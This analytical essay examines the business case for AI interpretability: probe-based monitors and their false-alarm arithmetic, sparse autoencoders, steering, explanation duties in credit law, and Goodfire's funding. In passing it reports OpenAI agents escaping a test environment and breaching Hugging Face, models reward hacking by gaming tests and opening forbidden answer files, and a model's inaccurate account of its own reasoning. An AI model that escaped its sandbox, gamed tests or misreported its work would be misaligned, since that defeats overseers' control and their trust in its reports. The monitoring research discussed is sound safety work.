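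According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes form the first layer of a monitoring system that covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement-learning runs. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read a full transcript. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This doesn't show how much the probes contributed, because the result is for the whole system, and the test used an incident that OpenAI already knew about.

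### How many alarms are false

In October 2026 Goodfire published figures for its monitor on Baseten, a platform where businesses run AI models. Goodfire's monitor cost $51 to run on 1,500 sessions, compared with $233 for a conventional monitor. It caught 94% of bad sessions and flagged 8.7% of safe ones.

That is a saving of nearly 80%, much less than the ten-thousandfold difference at Google, so the $51 presumably covers more than the probe's own computation. The saving could still be large. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's investigation of its own security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If each cost as much to check as a Baseten session, the total would be about $16 million with the monitor and $75 million without it.

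How useful the alarms are depends on how common bad sessions are. Suppose that 1% of the 1,500 sessions are bad:

- Of the 15 bad sessions, the monitor catches about 14.
- Of the 1,485 safe sessions, it flags about 129.
- It therefore raises about 143 alarms, of which 90% are false.

If only one session in a thousand is bad, about 99% of the alarms are false. A service with a million sessions a day, 1% of them bad, would receive about 86,000 false alarms daily, too many to handle by suspending accounts or having staff read the transcripts.

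The alarms are still useful as a first stage. Sending the 143 flagged sessions to the conventional monitor would cost about $22 at its average price, bringing the total to $73, less than a third of the cost of running that monitor on every session. This would not recover the missed session, and it would remove false alarms only to the extent that the conventional monitor can distinguish them from real ones.

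Google's error rates look better on the same assumption. If 1% of requests were attacks and the rest were ordinary coding, about 43% of the selected probe's alarms would be false, compared with about 25% of Flash's. The comparison with Baseten is loose because a session may contain many requests, giving a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. A security company would get more false alarms than these figures suggest, since its ordinary work looks suspicious. Flash flagged 14% of legitimate security questions, and the selected probe flagged 7%.

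Some kinds of bad behaviour occur in much more than 1% of cases. Goodfire studied reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task, and found it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three sets of agent tasks. This broad count includes attempts in which the model reasoned about hidden tests or copied remembered solutions. If the rate were 50%, about 8% of the alarms from a monitor with the Baseten figures would be false. A developer checking its own training runs may therefore get more use out of the same probe than a company screening the public's requests.

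Goodfire also reports that its probes catch cheating that a language model reading the written reasoning misses, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. It built the probes from a direction in the activations, found by comparing average activations on simple synthetic coding examples. A buyer who wants to catch cheating that leaves no trace in the text would have a reason to pay for a probe even if it weren't cheaper. Goodfire sells such tools, so an outside test of these claims would help.

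### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Developers can train a probe on the components of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of on raw activations. Researchers hoped that components with a clear meaning would make the monitor more reliable. For example, a probe that uses a component for "request for dangerous instructions" should be less likely to rely on an accidental feature of the training examples, such as their length.

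In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on this idea. The team trained both kinds of probe to recognise harmful intent in users' requests. A plain linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes restricted to a few SAE components did worse, especially on the unfamiliar kinds, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team concluded it should put less effort into basic research on SAEs. Several of its members, including Kramár, Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, later built the Gemini probes.

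This may be partly because an SAE rebuilds the activations imperfectly. A probe on the SAE's components therefore lacks some of the information available to a probe on the raw activations.

Also in 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea more widely in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using more than a hundred classification tasks. They concentrated on conditions in which SAEs might help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes won on some tasks, but with so many tasks and methods, some wins will be luck. So they tested whether a practitioner would do better by adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods and choosing among them all by their results on validation data. They found no consistent gain.

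Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an explainer for general readers, describes the wider disappointment after different teams mapping the same model found different components, and components that had looked precise turned out to be vague.

SAEs still have some uses. Goodfire staff told the podcast Latent Space that Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company they work with, uses SAE probes to detect personal data. They said that SAE features sometimes do worse than probes on raw activations, which is notable because Goodfire sells both. SAEs are also useful when the developer doesn't know what to look for, as in OpenAI's discovery of the toxic persona component.

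Goodfire's founders told The Cognitive Revolution that they have moved from SAEs towards studying the geometric structure of activations. One of the company's researchers, Nick Cammarata, argues that the problem SAEs were meant to solve was smaller than researchers thought. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron signals have one main function. If he is right, researchers could read many neurons directly. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is valuable but warns that the 90% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% that people have set beside it. He quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were far more excited than interpretability researchers. Even if the claim holds up, researchers would still have to show that readable neurons make a better monitor than a plain probe.

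### Steering against a prompt

Golden Gate Claude was the first example of steering that many people saw. Anthropic put it online for a day in May 2024 as a research demonstration, but nobody had compared it with the obvious alternative of telling Claude to keep mentioning the bridge.

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford published in 2025, makes that kind of comparison systematically. It tested how well steering methods could make two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, express each of hundreds of concepts while following an unrelated instruction. A language model graded every answer on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any of them is low. An answer that talks about the concept but ignores the instruction, which is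 typical of steering too hard, therefore gets no credit.

In AxBench, prompting steered models best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with SAE components was not competitive. A new method that learns a single direction from examples did considerably better than SAEs but worse than prompting. Potts, who has defended interpretability against its sceptics, co-wrote AxBench, so hostility towards the field can't explain the result.

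AxBench also tested how well methods detect whether a concept is present in a text. Simple methods that use activations, such as taking the difference between two averages, did best, and SAEs again did poorly. Internal methods were therefore good at detecting concepts but poor at steering the model.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, a later 2025 paper by several of the same researchers, reported that a better training objective substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. That may not be enough for a buyer. Steering takes little compute, since it adds one list of numbers to the activations, but so does a short instruction. Steering also requires access to the model's activations and someone who knows how strongly to apply it, while anyone can write an instruction.

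### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire tried to sell steering as a product. *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) announced a platform that let developers work with the features inside a model. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Strad, a newcomer to AI safety, describes a demonstration in which a user types "wise sage". Ember then finds features connected with philosophical and metaphorical language and changes their strength. The user could instead have asked the model to write like a wise sage, which AxBench suggests would usually work better.

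Ember could also build classifiers from features. In one example, Goodfire combined features for partial ownership stakes, gradual improvement and business expansion to classify the sentiment of financial text, with 75% accuracy. Strad does not report the same model's accuracy when asked for the sentiment directly, which a buyer would need to know to judge whether the classifier was any good.

In April 2025 Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A* still called Ember the company's flagship platform. In February 2026 Goodfire's *Our Series B* described a "model design environment" for studying models and data, improving behaviour and monitoring models in use. By September 2026 the product menu on Goodfire's website listed Silico but not Ember. Goodfire seems to have replaced Ember quietly.

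Silico's customers pay for help with research on their own models, whereas Ember let customers adjust someone else's. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes Silico as an agent that takes a research goal, plans experiments, runs them on the customer's models and returns results the customer can inspect. Its tools include probes, SAEs and methods for tracing behaviour back to training data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price as $1,000 a month for each enterprise user and says that Goodfire's custom research projects can easily reach seven figures.

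Booth describes how Goodfire has also extended its training on probe scores from hallucinations to cheating. Ordinary training had taught the models to open a forbidden answer file almost every time. Goodfire has so far tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

The evidence of a commercial advantage is strong only for probes. Google and Anthropic have both found, on their own models, that probes monitor requests about as accurately as a second model at a tiny fraction of the cost. Probes can also make training cheaper. Prasad and colleagues used them to compute rewards for about a ninetieth of what Gemini would have cost. Steering has no comparable advantage over prompting, and SAEs have none over plain probes when the developer already knows what to look for.

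Linear probes date from 2016, and a developer can train one without knowing how the model works internally. A company can therefore get the most useful product of interpretability without paying for mechanistic interpretability's larger goal of reverse-engineering models. Demand for probes still leads companies, including Google DeepMind, to employ some people who could do that work, but DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders after finding that plain probes worked better.

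## Do laws that require explanations create paying customers?

Companies may also pay to look inside their models because the law requires them to explain the models' decisions. Amodei expects interpretability to give Anthropic an edge in industries that value explanations, and lending is the obvious example. But these laws create demand for interpretability only if companies can't comply using cheaper methods. Whether they can depends on who has to explain what, and to whom.

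### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The information it disclosed suggested that she was creditworthy, contradicting its rating.

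In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard, and the complexity of the system is no excuse for failing to explain it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had thought the firm should instead hand over its formula, the value it had assigned the customer on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

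Under this ruling, a detailed account of a network's inner workings would not be a suitable explanation to send a customer. The firm doesn't need such an account to write a suitable explanation, since it can change the customer's data, run the model again and report the result.

The words "actually applied" give the firm a reason to check that its explanation is true. The judges held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the real score and the one it had described. A firm that claims trade secrecy must now show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case. An expert working for that court could use an internal analysis, though rerunning the model would answer most of the expert's likely questions. A company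 can also avoid much of the duty by paying an employee to make the decision, provided she really decides and doesn't just approve the score, and that compliance spending doesn't fund interpretability.

The EU's AI Act adds two further duties for systems it classes as high-risk, a category that includes credit scoring. Article 13 requires the company that supplies the system to make it transparent enough for the business using it to interpret the output, and to provide instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 86 requires the business using the system to give a person affected by a decision a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Neither article requires anyone to examine a model's internals, and good documentation plus a clear letter to the person affected would probably satisfy both.

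In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's main high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties but relies on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of it before those duties apply. The AI Act therefore gives suppliers little reason to include explanation tools in their 2027 budgets.

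### A refused loan

American law requires less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that rejects a credit applicant must be able to give her the specific principal reasons. Telling her she fell short of the minimum score isn't enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, though, the lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against her. It may list "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether she had moved too recently.

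For a few years the federal consumer regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), read this duty strictly where AI was involved. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that leaves it unable to give accurate reasons. A footnote warned that lenders who rely on after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to check them against the model. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) told lenders not to pick reasons from the checklist on the regulator's sample form when those aren't the real reasons. A law firm's note on JD Supra advised lenders to understand their models well enough to give clear and accurate reasons, and said that buying a model from another company doesn't remove the duty.

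The footnote came close to requiring lenders to verify their explanations, which interpretability could help with. But the CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The statute and the regulation remain, so a lender that sends out false reasons still breaks the law, though it has less cause to expect a federal regulator to check.

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to score applicants and refuses anyone below 620. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only debt and missed payments matter:

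| | No missed payments | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| **Low debt** | 700 | 680 |
| **High debt** | 660 | 580 |

An applicant with high debt and missed payments scores 580, so the lender refuses her. The notice need only list "debt" and "missed payments".

To rank the reasons, the lender would probably use a *post-hoc explanation*, an estimate made after the decision of how much each input mattered. The best-known method, SHAP, begins with a reference applicant, here one with low debt and no missed payments, and divides the 120-point gap between the inputs. Raising the debt first costs 40 points, while raising it after adding the missed payments costs 100. SHAP takes the average:

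debt = ½ × [(700 − 660) + (680 − 580)] = 70

missed payments = ½ × [(700 − 680) + (660 − 580)] = 50

So debt is the main reason. Now suppose the lender uses a different reference applicant, who also has high debt but hasn't missed a payment. The gap is now 80 points, all due to missed payments, so debt is no longer a reason. The network hasn't changed, and both calculations are correct. Regulation B's commentary allows such differences because it accepts comparisons either with applicants who barely passed or with all applicants.

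A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Here either change would have been enough. She would have scored 680 with low debt, or 660 without the missed payments. This explanation is probably the most useful thing to tell her, and it comes from running the actual model.

A mechanistic account would describe how the network arrived at 580. A researcher might find an internal component that is active only when high debt and missed payments occur together. If she switched it off and the score rose to 640, she would have shown that the combination caused the rejection, since the separate penalties of 40 and 20 points would have left the applicant above the threshold. This explanation is better than SHAP's, which spreads the effect of the combination over the two inputs. But anyone could have worked it out from the four numbers in the table. When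 a model has only a few dozen inputs, a lender can learn a great deal by changing them and watching the score, and the regulation doesn't require even that much.

An account of a network's internal workings would be more valuable when the network reads free text, such as emails or bank statements, because there is no short list of inputs to vary. It could also show that a network had inferred something the lender must not use, such as an applicant's race, from seemingly harmless data. A lender worried about discrimination claims might pay for that, although it can also compare refusal rates between groups without examining the model's internals.

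### Can a lender trust the estimates?

The loan example has only two inputs. With twenty, there are more than a million combinations, so SHAP software samples some of them or takes shortcuts. It may also have to score very unlikely applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. Another common method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation, so the explanation is only as good as the simple model's approximation of the network.

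*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reviews research on how such methods fail. Explanations from LIME and SHAP can misrepresent what the model did. Small changes to the data can produce drastically different explanations, and methods that alter the inputs are more prone to this than methods that use the model's gradients, which measure its sensitivity to each input. Researchers have also manipulated models so that the explanations look reasonable but mislead. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, so a lender has no standard test to run before relying on one.

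Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc methods are unsuited to adversarial settings, such as a refused applicant challenging a lender, because several different explanations can fit the same decision and the party doing the explaining can choose the one that suits it. Most of this evidence shows that the methods can fail, but not how often real lenders' notices are wrong.

If the law punished wrong explanations, these weaknesses would be a sales argument for interpretability. But a lender has another way out, which is to use a model simple enough to read. A decision tree is a series of if-then questions that anyone can follow. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

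score = *b* + *g*₁(income) + *g*₂(debt) + *g*₃(missed payments)

The lender can read each input's contribution directly from the model, so the explanation can't differ from the model. But the model misses the effects of combinations of inputs unless it includes a term for each one. In the loan example, a purely additive model that matched the other three scores would give the applicant 640, and she would get the loan.

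Experts disagree about how much accuracy lenders lose by using models that are easier to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report the European Banking Authority's view that more complex models may perform better but are harder to explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose 2019 paper they cite, argues that simpler models are not necessarily less accurate on well-organised data, which is what credit files mostly contain. If she is right, the lenders with the strictest duty to explain are also the ones who can most easily do without neural networks. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors already advises insurers to consider a simpler model where the risk is high or the explanation tools are weak.

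### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks also have to satisfy supervisors, who know far more than a refused applicant and might want a deeper explanation of a model. From 2011, US guidance on "model risk" (the danger of losing money through a faulty or misused model) told banks to have independent staff challenge their models and check that the design was sound.

In April 2026, three agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions "interpretability measures" as one check that may be practical for some models, alongside comparison with other models. It doesn't define the term, and a bank could reasonably take it to include SHAP. The guidance sets no enforceable standard, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism for ignoring it, although examiners may still act on unsafe practices or broken laws. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents,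 so it doesn't cover the large language models it might otherwise have pushed banks to study.

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, accompanied the change. It withdrew the 2011 guidance and a 1997 document on credit-scoring models, and announced a public request for information on banks' use of AI. The agency is still concerned about explainability. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes an OCC warning about "lack of explainability", listed alongside data poisoning and cybersecurity.

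In practice, bank examiners ask mostly about control. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 report based on unnamed sources, said they were asking about vendors, client data, human oversight and "kill switches". Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October they were also asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents. In November the OCC published a framework for its examiners that does cover generative AI and agents, but it creates no new requirements. According to the National Law Review's summary, *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the closest it comes to explanation is keeping records good enough to reconstruct what an AI system did.

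A bank can answer these questions with logs, access limits and staff who approve important actions. Some banks may add probes, which take little compute, to detect agents that exceed their authority, but this would be monitoring rather than explanation.

Some supervisors outside the United States ask for more. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a bank must not treat a third party's model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Applied literally, that would rule out every large language model on the market, since even the developers don't fully understand them.

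In their BIS paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain why the older rules suit such models badly. A language model picks its next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Banks seldom have the money or computing power to build their own models, and the companies that supply them may refuse to explain how they work. Monetary Authority of Singapore staff found no established methods for explaining what generative models produce. The BIS paper lists "mechanistic" and "probing-based" techniques in a footnote on ways to explain generative AI, and says new methods may prove useful to regulators. But its main proposal is for supervisors to accept some loss of explainability where a model performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. When a bank uses complex models to calculate how much capital it must hold, supervisors could restrict them to certain risks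 or set a minimum for the result.

Financial regulation is therefore unlikely to generate funding for research on frontier models. When supervisors encounter a model that nobody can explain, they tell the bank either to use a simpler one or to add human checks. Both remedies work today without any improvement in interpretability, whereas a supervisor who insisted on an internal explanation would have to wait for methods that may be years away.

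### Laws about frontier models

California and New York have passed laws for the largest AI developers, whose models interpretability researchers want to understand, but a developer can comply with both without paying for interpretability, by testing a model's outputs and writing up the results. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. They have to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act asks for similar documents and takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

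The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, goes further on audits, but it is voluntary. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor would examine the company's controls and could do so without looking at a model's activations.

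ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for admitting four outside assessors, and that one of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training. The accord may have helped Goodfire win that work, but OpenAI chose the method, and another company could sign the same accord and hire only firms that test outputs.

Lawsuits may matter more than either. California has sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face and what the state's attorney general describes as some 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A company defending itself in such a case would want evidence of why its agents behaved as they did, and the agents' written reasoning may not be enough. But companies usually learn they need this evidence after an incident, when it is too late to commission several years of basic research.

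Legislators who wanted to require interpretability outright would have trouble writing the rule. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that US agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, and count poor understanding of a system as part of its cost, which would create customers directly. But it also says that ranking companies by their interpretability efforts is currently difficult, and that standard measures might be premature. Without a measure, a purchasing officer can't tell a supplier that understands its model from one that has written a long document about it, and would end up rewarding the document.

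### Where the compliance money goes

Financial institutions raised explainability with their regulators more often than any other issue, according to a survey by the Institute of International Finance, a banking trade body, and the accounting firm EY, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models. When UK firms explain their models, they most often use SHAP and measures of feature importance, which rank a model's inputs by their influence. Free software exists for these methods, so a firm's main cost is the staff or consultants who run it.

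Firms that worry about explainability don't reliably spend money on it. McKinsey's *Building AI trust* (2024) reports that 40% of survey respondents named explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, while only 17% were working to reduce it. The survey counts firms rather than spending, so it doesn't measure the size of the market, but it does show that many firms that see the risk have so far accepted it.

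Consultants' offers also indicate what compliance money buys. After the US guidance changed, the consultancy CRA (2026) advertised help for banks with validation standards, sorting models by importance, and explainability and bias tests. Nearly all of this is documentation or outside testing, which helps banks, but hardly any of it would teach a researcher how a frontier model works.

In one kind of case, the law could require an explanation that only an internal method can supply. Suppose a bank has a language model read an applicant's statements and letters, decide on the loan and write the explanation. The explanation would be fluent but might be untrue. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a Claude model how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, but tracing its activations showed that it had used two parallel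 paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. A similar account from a bank's model would not describe the procedure "actually applied", so the European standard would give the bank a reason to examine the model's internals.

For such cases to produce much money, banks would have to let language models make lending decisions, courts would have to test the explanations, and interpretability methods would have to work on a model that reads whole documents. Banks would also need the model's activations, which they don't normally get when they rent a model. They could more easily have the language model extract a few facts, such as income and missed payments, and pass them to a scorecard that a clerk can read.

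## What have investors and buyers paid for since 2023?

Compliance budgets buy little research into how models work, but companies might still pay for interpretability tools because they find them useful. Startups offer some evidence about whether they do, because they usually announce the money they raise. Investors buy shares because they expect customers to come, so only payments from customers show that the tools are worth their price to the companies that use them. Investors' money still pays researchers' salaries in the meantime, so donors have to count it when they judge how neglected the field is.

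### Goodfire's three rounds

Goodfire, which built the Baseten monitor, is the best-known interpretability startup. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, and chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup Ho had founded, and its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Goodfire sold shares in three rounds, a seed round, a Series A and a Series B, in about eighteen months.

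| Date | Raised | Lead investor | What Goodfire offered | Partners it named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7M (seed) | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Tools for debugging and editing models | None |
| April 2025 | $50M (Series A) | Menlo Ventures | Ember, a platform for working with a model's features | Arc Institute |
| February 2026 | $150M (Series B), at a valuation of $1.25B | B Capital | A "model design environment" for training, monitoring and scientific discovery | Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic, Microsoft, Prima Mente |

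That makes $207 million in all. Over the same period, Goodfire narrowed its target customers. In 2024 Deng wrote that interpretability could spare developers expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompt writing, a pitch to almost anyone who builds on a language model. By the Series B, Goodfire said it works "deeply and selectively" with teams building high-stakes or frontier systems, and invited a few "design partners" who want custom models. AxBench's results suggest that businesses that only rent a model will usually do better to rewrite their prompts, which would leave those that train or adapt models as customers.

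Investors also paid for research that has no buyer yet. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported that the Series B would fund research as well as the platform. It also described a method called SPD, which Goodfire developed with earlier funding. SPD identifies components of a model that may contribute to an answer, then removes them one at a time. If the answer doesn't change, the removed component played no part in it. This work is close to the original aim of mechanistic interpretability, and a donor might otherwise have paid for it. Goodfire hasn't published how it divides its budget, but if a quarter of the $207 million it has raised went to such work, that would be about $52 million.

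Other startups, including Guide Labs, Leap Labs, Martian, Conjecture, CTGT and Tilde, have also done interpretability research or built products on it, and their histories can't be inferred from Goodfire's. Companies make news when they raise money but seldom when they switch to another business, so judging the market by its most prominent firm probably makes it look healthier than it is.

### The reasons investors gave

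The reasons Goodfire's investors gave in public were commercial. Nnamdi Iregbulem of Lightspeed, which led the seed round, called interpretability a critical layer of the AI industry's technology that would let developers work with models in new ways. For the Series A, SVDaily quoted Deedy Das of Menlo, who said that Goodfire would help enterprises understand, guide and control their AI systems. Neither mentioned catastrophe, which suggests that the funding reflects commercial demand. If the investors were mostly people worried about catastrophe, it would be a kind of philanthropy and little evidence of that demand.

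Anthropic also invested in Goodfire's Series A, and Amodei gave a safety reason. He called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for turning black-box networks into systems that people can understand and steer, which he considers a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly. The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic invested $1 million and that this was its first direct investment in another startup. That is 2% of the round and about 0.5% of everything Goodfire has raised. Anthropic also hopes to gain commercially from interpretability, so the investment wasn't purely for safety.

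A small stake can still attract larger ones, since other investors may take a leading AI company's backing as a sign of quality. Anthropic's stake is more likely to have attracted B Capital than Lightspeed or Menlo, which had both invested in the seed round eight months before Anthropic did. B Capital first appears as an investor in the same round as Anthropic and led the next one, though its reasons aren't public.

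The safety-motivated share may be larger than half a percent, because most of the other backers gave no reason in the announcements. They include Juniper Ventures and Mythos Ventures in the seed round and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, in the Series B. Goodfire's seed announcement listed reducing catastrophic risks among its aims, and the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Some of its staff left nonprofits they had founded. If they earn less than a large AI company would pay them, they are subsidising the work in a way that funding tables leave out.

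### What $1.25 billion means

Goodfire's Series B investors paid $150 million, not the $1.25 billion at which the round valued the company. A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. If the figure includes the new money, as such figures often do, the investors bought 12% of the company (150/1,250), and the other 88% was valued at the same price per share.

An investor can agree to that price while believing that the company will probably fail. Suppose she wants her money to grow by 20% a year on average over seven years, and thinks there is a 10% chance that Goodfire succeeds and a 90% chance that its shares end up worthless. She will accept the price if a successful Goodfire would be worth

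(1.25 × 1.2⁷) ÷ 0.1 ≈ $45 billion

This ignores later funding rounds, which would shrink her share. But it shows how an investor can accept a valuation of more than a billion dollars while thinking that most companies will never pay for interpretability. She needs only a modest chance that it becomes a standard part of building AI.

The valuation also reflects the most eager bidder's view, since an investor who thought Goodfire was worth $300 million would have stayed out. Menlo invested in the seed round before leading the Series A, and B Capital invested in the Series A before leading the Series B. Existing shareholders know the company better than outsiders do, so their decision to buy more is a good sign. But they also benefit when a new round raises the value of the shares they already hold, so a bid from a new investor would be a better test of the price.

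### Partners and customers

Goodfire has publicly named eight organisations it works with. Four appear in the Series B announcement, and the others are Rakuten, Baseten, OpenAI and Radical AI, with which Goodfire announced a materials science partnership in July 2025. Four of the eight (the Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic, Prima Mente and Radical AI) work in biology, medicine or materials, where demand for interpretability has little to do with alignment.

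A design partner may pay full price for a product, or get it cheaply in return for advice and permission to use its name. SiliconANGLE calls Prima Mente one of Goodfire's first customers, which suggests that it pays. Patrick Hsu, co-founder of the Arc Institute, praised Goodfire's tools in the Series A announcement for extracting new biological concepts from the DNA model Evo 2. His praise is evidence that the tools are useful to scientists, but it doesn't show what the institute would pay for them.

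Revenue figures would settle much of this, but neither the seed announcement nor the Series B announcement gives any. At 25 times annual revenue, a generous multiple, a valuation of $1.25 billion would correspond to revenue of $50 million a year. Silico's list price comes to $12,000 a year for each enterprise user, and custom projects can run to seven figures. Goodfire could therefore earn $50 million from about 4,200 users at the list price, or from fifty projects at $1 million each. Fifty organisations with their own models and $1 million to spend on understanding them is plausible in the long run, but it is several times the number of partners Goodfire has named, and some of those may pay much less.

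In 2024, Deng's evidence of demand for interpretability was a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour. The survey doesn't show how many would pay for interpretability, because many of their companies could have dealt with the problem by changing the prompt or the supplier, or by giving up on the project.

### OpenAI's approach

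The outside bid for Goodfire seems to have come in the summer of 2026. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to work out how the company's models had caused security breaches. According to IT之家's fuller account of the report, people familiar with the talks said that a senior OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. The proposed price was over four times Goodfire's February valuation. The two companies did not agree on a purchase. Goodfire's management thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run.

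All of this comes from unnamed sources, and it is unclear how firm the proposal was. The Information's headline says that OpenAI "explored" a purchase, which could cover anything from a written offer to a number mentioned in a meeting. A startup that will need to raise more money also benefits when people hear that it turned down $5 billion. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* treats the report as a refusal by Goodfire and tells readers to draw their own conclusions about its motives.

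If the report is right, it is the best evidence so far that a large AI company will pay a lot for interpretability. But OpenAI's price may have covered other things too.

Investors and buyers have paid partly for researchers, who are scarce. In its Series A announcement, Goodfire said that its staff had written three of the most-cited papers in mechanistic interpretability and had pioneered sparse autoencoders. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, whose disputed audits suggest that many neurons can be read directly. OpenAI could have tried to hire such people one by one, but buying the company would have brought in the whole team and its software. If most of the $5 billion was for people, the price would reflect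 the shortage of researchers more than demand for the product. In that case, donors could help relieve the shortage by funding the training of more researchers.

OpenAI also had an urgent problem, because its agents had just broken into another firm. A company in that position will pay more for an explanation than it would have a year earlier, and more than a company without such trouble. According to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*, The Information also reported that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm known for auditing cryptocurrency projects. OpenAI seems to have been looking for security expertise in general, not only interpretability, and a price paid in those months may not hold once the pressure eases.

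Owning Goodfire would also have been valuable to OpenAI because it could have kept the tools and researchers from its competitors. Goodfire's reason for staying independent therefore makes commercial sense. Anthropic and Google would hardly let an OpenAI subsidiary examine the activations of their unreleased models, so Goodfire would probably have lost the other developers as customers if it had sold to one. Turning down $5 billion is a large bet that several developers will pay. But Goodfire's leaders also say they want safe AI everywhere, and someone who wanted every developer to use these tools might refuse the same offer even if she expected to earn less. The report doesn't give enough information to tell the two motives apart.

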